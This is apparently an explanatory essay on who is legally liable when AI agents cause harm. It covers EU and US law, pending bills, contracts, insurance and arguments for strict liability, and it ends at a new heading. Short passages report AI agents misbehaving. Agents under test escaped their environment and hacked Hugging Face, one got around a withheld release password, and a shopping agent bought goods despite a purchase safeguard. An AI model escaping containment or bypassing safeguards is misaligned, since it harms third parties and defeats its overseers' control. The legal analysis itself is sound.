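The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left out products launched that day, and a correction in May 2026 included them. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and claimants then sue under that law.

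The Directive expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points out. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider the product's likely use and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

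A business that simply uses a bought AI agent is not liable under the Directive. It counts as a manufacturer if it does any of the following:

- develops the AI agent for its own use
- has another company design the AI agent for it
- puts its own name or trademark on the AI agent and so presents itself as the maker
- substantially modifies the AI agent without the original manufacturer's involvement, then supplies it or puts it into service

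Product safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Writing ordinary instructions for a scheduling AI agent is probably not a substantial modification by the deployer, but connecting the agent to a building's heating controls probably is, if the developer never planned for that.

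Branding is a less certain basis for liability. An airline that puts its logo on an AI agent it bought looks like a manufacturer, but a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. The airline could argue that the developer had already put the agent on the market, so the airline could not have put it into service. Courts have not yet decided how that argument applies to AI agents.

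### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used professionally. It covers financial losses only if they result from one of these harms, such as wages lost because of an injury.

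These limits exclude much of the harm that an AI agent can do through a computer system. If an AI agent's faulty software release shut down a cold store, the business that lost its medicines could not claim, although a patient who became ill after taking a spoiled dose could. The man whose AI agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos lost only money, so he could not claim either. The customers whose details an AI agent exposed to identity thieves also could not claim, because the thieves copied the data without destroying or corrupting it. Those customers would have to use data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

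A manufacturer has several defences. It can prove that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, but this defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within the manufacturer's control. It can also prove that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

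The last defence matters most for AI agents, which sometimes do harmful things nobody expected. The test is what science could have revealed, not what the company knew, so the defence is narrower than it sounds. Member states may also remove it for particular kinds of product. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though carelessness by the injured person can.

Under the Directive, a court can also order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has once a claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. British safety law goes further by making an employer prove that it could not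 reasonably have done more.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the rules for employers who run robots. It applies to deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and give competent, trained people the authority to oversee the system. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

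These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law took effect on 27 July. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers must already support their staff's understanding of AI.

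Most deployers will answer to national regulators. The European Union gave its AI Office exclusive powers mainly over companies that build AI systems on their own models, including deployers in the same corporate group. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined, but none of the money goes to an injured person. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of the deployer's worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for smaller companies.

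Many AI agents are not high-risk. An agent that books travel or repairs a company's code would normally fall outside Article 26, however much damage it did.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have connected deployers' safety duties to damages. It kept the requirement of fault but made causation easier to prove. If a claimant proved that a deployer had ignored the instructions for a high-risk AI system, and that the system's output had caused the harm, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the deployer rebutted the presumption. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

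The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a claimant can still cite a breach of it as evidence of carelessness, but national law determines how much that helps. The Product Liability Directive's easier rules on proof do not help a claimant against a deployer that is not also a manufacturer.

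### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

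The ruling suggests that an AI agent's answers still count as the business's own even if the business puts "AI can make mistakes, please check" under them. A warning is an especially weak defense against claims by third parties, because they cannot make readers check the answers. For example, Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

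The ruling concerns statements, not actions such as payments or software releases, and Schneier was careful to write "if the German ruling holds". A company that is responsible for a statement also may not owe damages for it. German courts can order a company to stop publishing a falsehood even without proof that it was at fault, but they usually award damages only if it acted intentionally or carelessly.

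Warnings still have some legal value under the Product Liability Directive. Labels and instructions affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a user who ignored a clear warning may receive less compensation.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

In the United States, the basic claim against a deployer is ordinary negligence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider, for example, how carefully a company chose its AI vendor. A deployer can answer that its precautions were reasonable, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the claimant was partly to blame.

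American negligence law covers some losses that the EU Directive leaves out, such as damage to business property, so the cold store's tenant could claim for its medicines. But courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, and they disagree about whether people can claim when a company has exposed their data but nobody has yet misused it.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan 2026). The law does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can blame other people or companies.

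Under California's AB 316, the careful company whose AI agent got around a withheld release password could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that it took every reasonable precaution, and it would probably win. The law therefore changes little for careful deployers, or for careless ones, who never had a strong argument from autonomy.

Srinivasan also questions the legal assumption that harm can always be traced to a developer, a deployer or a user. She wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make an AI agent's actions traceable.

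### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than on new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 29 September 2026, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it specified no penalty.

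This policy depends on claimants being able to win. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful companies have to be. How developers and deployers should share responsibility is also unsettled, since both affect what an AI agent does. Bessent spoke of creators, so a business that merely uses an AI agent has little idea whether it would be liable.

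Criminal liability is also hard to establish when no human intended the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human at OpenAI had asked for the attack. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the present law.

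Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, argued in the same article that after several such attacks a company can no longer claim ignorance. The argument would be enough for OSHA but is less convincing under the hacking law, because a company can know that AI agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one is breaking into a particular system now.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could fill part of the gap. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

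### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make the makers and users of AI agents liable for hacking. Hawley announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported two days later that the senators had introduced it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and apply different tests to operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators push AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks") (Yeh, 2026). An operator, which would include a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent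 could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases.

On this account, the bill would be less strict for deployers than OSHA is for employers, because only developers would be liable for what they should have known. A deployer that never looked into what its AI agent could do might avoid liability.

Other proposals also concentrate on developers:

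- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft released in October 2026, would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.
- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Individuals could sue in federal court.
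- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

(Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists as S. 5051, is about access to AI services, to judge by its full title.)

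None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Rossini (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for developers. None of the proposals would make an ordinary deployer strictly liable for what its AI agent does.

### How contracts move the loss

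While the law remains unsettled, companies use contracts to decide among themselves who pays. A developer's terms commonly cap its liability to a deployer, often at the fees the deployer paid over the previous year. They may also require the deployer to cover claims arising from its use of the AI agent, the kind of indemnity that Litton never obtained from Ford. The deployer may in turn use its own terms to tell users to check the AI agent's work and accept responsibility for it.

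Suppose a deployer pays $60,000 a year for an AI agent that causes $500,000 of damage to a stranger's property, and the stranger wins a negligence suit against the deployer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the deployer bears at least $440,000 of the loss, even if the developer was mostly to blame.

The cap does not apply if the stranger sues the developer instead, because she never agreed to the developer's terms. If she wins, the developer owes her the full $500,000 and can then use the indemnity to recover that money from the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt and cannot pay, the developer bears the loss.

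The Product Liability Directive explicitly bars contracts from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, even if that person agreed to the terms. Companies can still divide the cost between themselves. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to reclaim damages from that firm.

A disclaimer can also hurt the deployer that accepts it. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that developers may face claims for failing to warn deployers about the risks of autonomous operation, which gives them a reason to describe those risks in detail. A deployer that has read such a warning will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

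### The rules compared

The table covers the rules already made and the main Senate bill.

| Rule | Who is liable | Is fault required? | Losses that count | Main defences left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products from 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, including a deployer that builds or substantially modifies the AI agent | No, but the product must be defective | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Nobody could have discovered the defect; a legal requirement caused it; the injured person was at fault |
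| EU AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The regulator must show a breach of duty | None; the penalty is a fine | The deployer met its duties; the system is not high-risk |
| German ruling on AI summaries, June 2026 | Google, for summaries it generates | Usually, for damages | Harm from false statements | The statement was true; telling users to check is not enough |
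| US negligence law | Any company whose carelessness caused the harm | Yes | Injury and property damage, but rarely money alone | Reasonable care; unforeseeable harm; the claimant's own fault |
| California's AB 316, since January 2026 | Creates no new liability; covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Depends on the underlying claim | Those of the underlying claim | Any except that the AI acted autonomously |
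| Hawley–Murphy bill, not law | Operators and developers of AI agents that hack | Yes: knowledge for operators, missing safeguards and at least constructive knowledge for developers | Damage and loss from hacking | Operators: they did not know; developers: reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know |

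## The argument for strict liability of deployers, premise by premise

A deployer that took reasonable care usually owes nothing to a stranger whom its AI agent harmed, unless European law counts the deployer as a manufacturer. People who want deployers to pay anyway give much the same reasons that led legislatures to make employers pay for injuries at work. Their argument has six premises:

1. The deployer controls where and how the AI agent works.
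2. Some harm is a predictable cost of using it.
3. Fault is hard to prove.
4. Whoever pays for the harm will take precautions and limit use.
5. Victims can do little to protect themselves.
6. Deployers can insure against the losses.

If all six hold, deployers should pay for the harm their AI agents cause, however careful they were.

### Control over the work

An employer controls most of what makes a robot dangerous in use. The Michigan die-casting company bought its robot second-hand, but it chose the fence, the gaps and the pole.

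A deployer has only partial control over an AI agent. It sets the agent's permissions and approval steps, but IMDA's working group noted that it has less control over an off-the-shelf product than over a custom one. It also cannot retrain the model, and training affects whether the agent obeys instructions at all.

Strict liability could therefore make a deployer pay for a flaw it cannot see or repair, while the developer pays nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can reduce it, any company free of liability will invest too little in doing so.

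Supporters can reply that the deployer need not bear the whole loss in the end. The Singapore group discussed a scheme in which several companies, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, would all be strictly liable. The victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how much each controlled. The law could also name one company to pay first. The group expected disputes between the companies to be slow and technical, and thought it would be hard to decide which company should pay first. But the victim would not have to wait for the companies to settle their disputes.

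A scheme like this would need to give the deployer an explicit right to recover money from the other companies. Litton had no such right against Ford, and paid for an accident that it blamed on Ford's training. The deployer's control is a good reason to let victims claim from it, but does little to justify exempting the developer from liability.

### Harm as a predictable cost

Employers can predict robot injuries in general terms. They know that machines jam and people reach in, and a large employer can estimate from past claims how often someone will get hurt.

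Deployers also know that AI agents make mistakes, even with safeguards. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel concludes that AI agents can cause harm even when nobody has been grossly careless. Someone must then bear a loss that care would not have prevented, and Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate rule for such losses.

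It is harder to predict what kind of harm an AI agent will do. Negligence law requires that the type of harm be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. The Singapore group gave the example of a company whose AI trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company could not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen financial losses, such as those from bad trades, so it might still be liable. As AI agents take on more varied work, they may cause types of harm that nobody foresaw.

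Some members of the group answered that everyone knows AI agents act unexpectedly, so a company that gives one a lot of freedom accepts the risk. This is a weak basis for a negligence claim, because a company that knows only that something unexpected may happen does not know what to guard against. It is a better argument for strict liability, which can apply even when the company missed no precaution. A deployer that cannot predict the harm can still decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

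### The difficulty of proving fault

After a robot accident, much of the evidence is visible. An inspector can measure a gap in a fence, and co-workers can describe what people usually did. Even so, an injured worker does not have to prove fault to receive workers' compensation, and in Britain the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Much of the evidence about an AI agent is inside a model. The Singapore group noted that an expert can examine ordinary code, but this is expensive and the developer may refuse to hand over the code. To find fault with a trained model, the expert would also have to judge whether the training data were good enough, and there is no settled standard for that. The AI agent's written reasoning may not accurately show why it acted. Some members thought it would be nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong. Others thought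 courts could adapt, as they have with other complicated evidence.

A claimant may not need to look inside the model to prove fault. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that people can prove it indirectly. His title refers to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. He adds that modern machines keep detailed records. His objection is strong in many cases against deployers. If the log shows that a company gave its AI agent a password the agent did not need, the claimant can prove carelessness without explaining how the model works.

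But an accident suggests carelessness only if careful companies rarely have similar accidents. If AI agents sometimes break into systems even when the deployer has done everything right, a break-in is weak evidence of carelessness. The deployer may also control the log. Even Yao, who would hold a missing log against the company responsible for it, accepts that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is truly unavailable.

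Difficulty of proof is therefore as good an argument for requiring logs, or for making the deployer prove it was careful, as for strict liability. Strict liability would also leave some problems of proof. For example, a victim of identity theft would still have to show that the thieves got the data from this leak and not another.

### Where jurors put the AI system's share of the blame

Even with good evidence, a jury may blame the AI system, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where jurors place blame, using 199 American participants as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a scam using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

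The experiment had three stages. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and answered once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

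Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI system at least once. They did so in about a quarter of all answers, most often in the leaked manuscript and deleted data cases, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm.

Three participants first gave the same answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Their second answers were very different. The last column applies them to a $100,000 loss, assuming that the victim's share reduces the damages and everyone else can pay.

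| What happened to the AI system's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| All three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The victim and the user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

If the deployer should take on all of the AI system's fault, as an employer does for an employee, then some blame went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 answers (73%). The misplaced blame went only to the victim in 23 of these answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. If the AI system's fault should instead be divided among the deployer, user and victim in proportion to their existing shares, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

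The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because the higher one includes participants who merely scaled up their first answers. Even the lower figure may be too high, because every participant had to remove the AI system, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. The participants also worked alone online, without the discussion that a real jury has.

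The researchers wrote all four cases so that the victim was partly at fault. In the data case, for example, he had ignored two emails recommending backups. Jurors would have less reason to shift blame onto a third-party victim who had never dealt with the AI agent.

Shifting blame to the user can still hurt the victim, because the user may have no money. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer in the table would owe $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that the victim can collect the full damages from either. The third stage of their study suggests that jurors would not invent fault to exploit such a rule. Among participants who had learned about a threshold that changed who got paid, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not.

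The proposal would not help a victim if the deployer was careful, or if the victim was blamed for what the AI system did. Strict liability would solve the first problem, but it would solve the second only if the victim's own carelessness did not reduce the damages.

### How payment affects precautions and use

Making employers pay for injuries has probably reduced them, although some of the fall in claims may reflect unreported injuries. This doesn't show that strict liability would prevent more injuries than a negligence rule, because a negligence rule also makes negligent companies pay.

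Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gave the standard economic argument. The number of accidents a company causes depends on both how carefully it does something and how much of it it does. Negligence rules control the level of care but mostly leave out the amount of activity.

Suppose an AI agent pays invoices and earns its deployer $1,300 a month before safety costs. Each month there is a 4% chance of an incident that costs strangers $50,000, so the average harm is $2,000 a month. A human check costs $1,000 a month and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the average harm to $500. The check prevents $1,500 of harm a month for $1,000, so assume that a court would expect a careful deployer to have it.

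| Deployer's choice | Deployer's monthly gain under negligence | Deployer's monthly gain under strict liability | Society's monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI agent without the check | −$700 | −$700 | −$700 |
| Use it with the check | +$300 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Stop using it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the deployer adds the check and keeps a $300 gain. It owes nothing for the remaining incidents, but these cost strangers an average of $500 a month, so society loses $200. Under strict liability, the deployer also has to pay that $500, so it stops using the AI agent.

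In Shavell's notation, *x* is the level of care, *y* is the amount of activity and *l(x)* is the expected loss from each unit of activity. Society's gain is

*W = a(x, y) − y · l(x)*

where *a(x, y)* is the company's own benefit after the cost of care. Under strict liability the company pays *y · l(x)*, so it does best by choosing what is best for society. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care ignores that term and does too much.

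A court could in theory fix this by calling excessive use careless. Shavell thought courts would struggle to do so, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. They would find it just as hard to decide how many invoices a company ought to give its AI agent. Similarly, he argued that under a negligence rule, companies will neglect safety research if the standard of care does not cover it.

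In this example, the two rules lead to different choices only if the AI agent earns between $1,000 and $1,500 a month before safety costs. Under either rule, the deployer stops using the agent if it earns less and keeps using it with the check if it earns more. In the latter case, the rules differ only in who bears the remaining $500. Strict liability would therefore not end the use of valuable AI agents.

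The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that legal disputes cost nothing and that the company can pay damages. A deployer with only $10,000 to lose would skip the check under both rules, because the check would cost $1,000 a month and save it at most $400. The model also assumes that the company receives all the benefits. If customers gained another $250 a month that they did not pay for, the AI agent would leave society $50 better off, but strict liability would still stop the company from using it.

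The biggest practical problem is that nobody has reliable incident rates for AI agents. In the example, the result depends on whether the chance of an incident with the check is above or below 0.6% a month ($300 divided by $50,000), and real deployers do not know their rates that precisely. Robot employers at least have decades of accident records, even if those records describe robots poorly.

Uncertainty affects both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to judge after the event whether the check was worth its cost. Under strict liability, the deployer makes that judgement, and it has better access than a court to its own logs and near misses. But a deployer that guesses badly will still use its AI agent too much or too little.

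Some members of the Singapore group worried that strict liability would treat companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as companies that did not, and so discourage investment. Shavell's model does not support this, because the careful deployer in the example would pay an average of $500 a month in damages and the careless one $2,000. Other members replied that a careful company still chose to use something it knew to be unpredictable.

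The group's worry about users is more convincing. A user who never pays for an AI agent's mistakes has less reason to give it clear instructions or watch what it does. If the user is the deployer's employee, the deployer can train and discipline them, as an employer does with a robot operator. The deployer has much less influence over a customer.

Liability also applies only after someone has been hurt. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse for developers of the most advanced models, because society relies on those developers to discover the risks. He wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance. Employers are already subject to both liability and preventive rules.

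### What victims can do, and what they agreed to

A robot operator can do much to avoid injury, such as stopping the robot or locking out its power, but people predictably forget or skip these steps.

Third parties can usually do much less about a deployer's AI agent than workers can about an employer's robot, so this premise fits deployers better than employers. For example, a customer can choose which company stores her files, but she cannot check whose AI agents might attack that company.

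The argument for strict liability does not fit every victim. The Singapore group asked whether businesses whose systems AI agents use should have to protect themselves, for example with tests that block automated visitors. When both sides can prevent accidents, no liability rule gives both the right incentives, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. Shavell found that strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. He thought this helped explain why the law imposes strict liability on owners of wild animals, whose victims are usually going about their ordinary lives.

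In Shavell's economic model, the incentive argument for strict liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger, because strangers, unlike well-informed workers, cannot demand extra pay for danger.

Workers' compensation, however, is a weak precedent for making deployers pay third parties in full, because it was a bargain in which employers and workers each gave something up. Deployers who were strictly liable to third parties for full damages would get nothing from them in return.

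A legislature could create a similar exchange. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation for physical injuries from AI systems. Manufacturers and deployers would pay fixed benefits without proof of fault, and injured people could no longer sue over those injuries. Unlike workers' compensation, the scheme would also pay something for losses such as pain.

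Third parties would not have agreed to these limits, but individual workers did not negotiate workers' compensation either. It is harder to say whether the exchange would be fair to third parties. Workers got a more reliable payment from a company that also paid their wages, whereas a third party would give up the right to full damages from a careless deployer and might never benefit from the deployer's AI agent.

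### Whether deployers can get insurance

Insurance works well for robot injuries because insurers have long records of claims for each type of work, and because accidents at different workplaces are mostly independent of each other.

Insurers are much less comfortable with AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a warning that policies that do not mention AI could also lead to disputes over claims, including those by third parties.

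New types of cover are appearing. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the risk that remains. Monitoring would also produce the incident data that insurers need. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, all of which would pay for 200 of the $50,000 incidents in the example above.

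A larger obstacle is that many deployers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% monthly chance of a $50,000 incident. If the incidents are unrelated, the insurer pays for about ten a month, or $500,000, and rarely for more than twenty. If the whole risk instead comes from one flaw in a shared model, which affects every deployer at once, the insurer pays $50 million in about one month out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. The average cost is the same, but the insurer must have $50 million available at any time, and will charge much more or refuse cover.

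Capping the total payout would make this risk easier to insure but leave some victims unpaid. Insurers could also charge less to deployers that use different models or have a person approve risky steps. Even with these measures, the comparison with robots would not fully hold.

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, objects to strict liability even where insurance is available. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) argues against the common view that difficulty of proof justifies strict liability for companies that sell AI. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if the company's insurer has to cover the same injuries, the public pays for both policies, through its own premiums and through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it made AI safer.

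This objection is strongest for medical bills. Health insurance does not cover money lost to identity theft, so there is less duplication in many cases involving AI agents.

Insurance costs could also affect competition. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that large companies can afford the insurance, testing and lawyers that special AI liability rules require, while small firms and nonprofits generally cannot. This is a real drawback, but a small firm's AI agent can do as much damage as a large firm's, and exempting small firms would leave their victims to bear the losses.

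### Losses that are only financial

Robots injure people physically, whereas AI agents more often cause financial losses, which can spread much further. If an AI agent's faulty update shuts down a payment service for a day, thousands of shops lose sales, their suppliers lose orders, and some of their staff lose shifts. Courts usually reject strangers' negligence claims for such losses, partly because it is hard to know where liability should stop.

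Some members of the Singapore group feared that strict liability would expose companies to open-ended claims and keep them out of some markets. They argued that defective products and hazardous activities have a clearer scope than AI agents. The group doubted that a company providing an AI agent would owe a duty to everyone the agent might affect, even under negligence law.

Logue would not extend his no-fault scheme to AI systems that give financial or legal advice, because the remaining risk in financial advice comes from the market. A crash hits every investor at once, and no adviser can prevent it. But he would keep strict liability for failures to carry out a transaction properly, which seems to cover an AI agent that sends a payment to the wrong account. This distinction is a reason to define carefully which financial losses count, rather than to exclude them all.

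### Strict liability for all AI agents or only some

In a direct attack on the whole idea, Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons against strict liability for all harm from AI:

- AI systems are too varied for one rule. A treadmill that uses AI is not as dangerous as a demolition robot.
- Ordinary negligence and product liability are flexible and have coped with new technologies before. Legislatures can write specific rules for potential catastrophes, and insurance can cover most harm for which nobody is legally at fault.
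- No existing theory of tort law could justify strict liability for AI alone while most other activities stay under ordinary rules.

The point about variety is right, but it is compatible with strict liability where AI agents can do serious damage. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different cases. Henderson's reliance on insurance looks optimistic when insurers are adding exclusions, although he expects new insurance markets to develop.

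His objection to separate rules for AI is the most serious. Suppose a company can give a task to a careful employee or an AI agent. Each month, the employee has a 2% chance of making a $50,000 mistake that no reasonable person would have avoided, and the AI agent has a 1% chance. The company owes nothing for the employee's blameless mistakes, but under strict liability it would owe an average of $500 a month for the AI agent's. It might choose the employee, even though the employee would harm strangers twice as often. Holding the AI agent to the standard of a competent human would avoid this problem but leave victims of blameless mistakes uncompensated.

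American courts already impose strict liability for some dangerous activities, such as blasting. This rule grew out of the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of the Singapore group saw a useful parallel with an AI agent that acts unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that the rule could apply when a company loses control of AI software that was supposed to stay in an isolated test environment.

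The main legal difficulty is that American courts generally do not apply the rule to common activities. Desai thinks that escaped experimental systems could qualify as uncommon, but an ordinary invoice-paying AI agent probably could not. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement, since a common activity can be just as dangerous as a rare one. If he is right, the spread of AI agents is no reason to exempt them from the rule.

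The line between strict liability and negligence could also depend on predictability. At the We Robot conference in 2026, Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo compared nineteenth-century balloons with railways, according to netwars' *The railway and the balloon*. Balloonists could not steer, so American law made them pay for crash damage however careful they had been. Railways caused far more disruption but were predictable, and their owners paid only if they were negligent. By this comparison, an AI agent that can only propose calendar appointments is closer to a railway, while one with broad access to a company's systems and the internet is closer to a balloon.

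The Singapore group discussed several compromises without recommending any. A legislature could limit strict liability to high-risk uses, cap what a company has to pay, or cover only people closely connected to the incident. It could also apply the rule only to services for consumers, though this might exclude a business like the cold store's tenant, which had no dealings with the deployer. Or it could keep negligence but presume that the deployer was careless unless the deployer proves otherwise.

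A cap on liability would do most to make the risk insurable, because an insurer could calculate the largest possible claim. A presumption of carelessness would most help victims who cannot get the evidence. But it would not help them against a deployer that can prove it was careful, which is the case where strict liability and negligence give different results.

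## Employer rules applied to three AI agent incidents

A legislature could adapt any of several employer rules for deployers of AI agents. Applying four of them to the same three incidents shows who would pay, how much victims would receive, and which precautions would save the deployer money. One incident is hypothetical, and the other two happened in 2026.

### A personal assistant that breaks into a server

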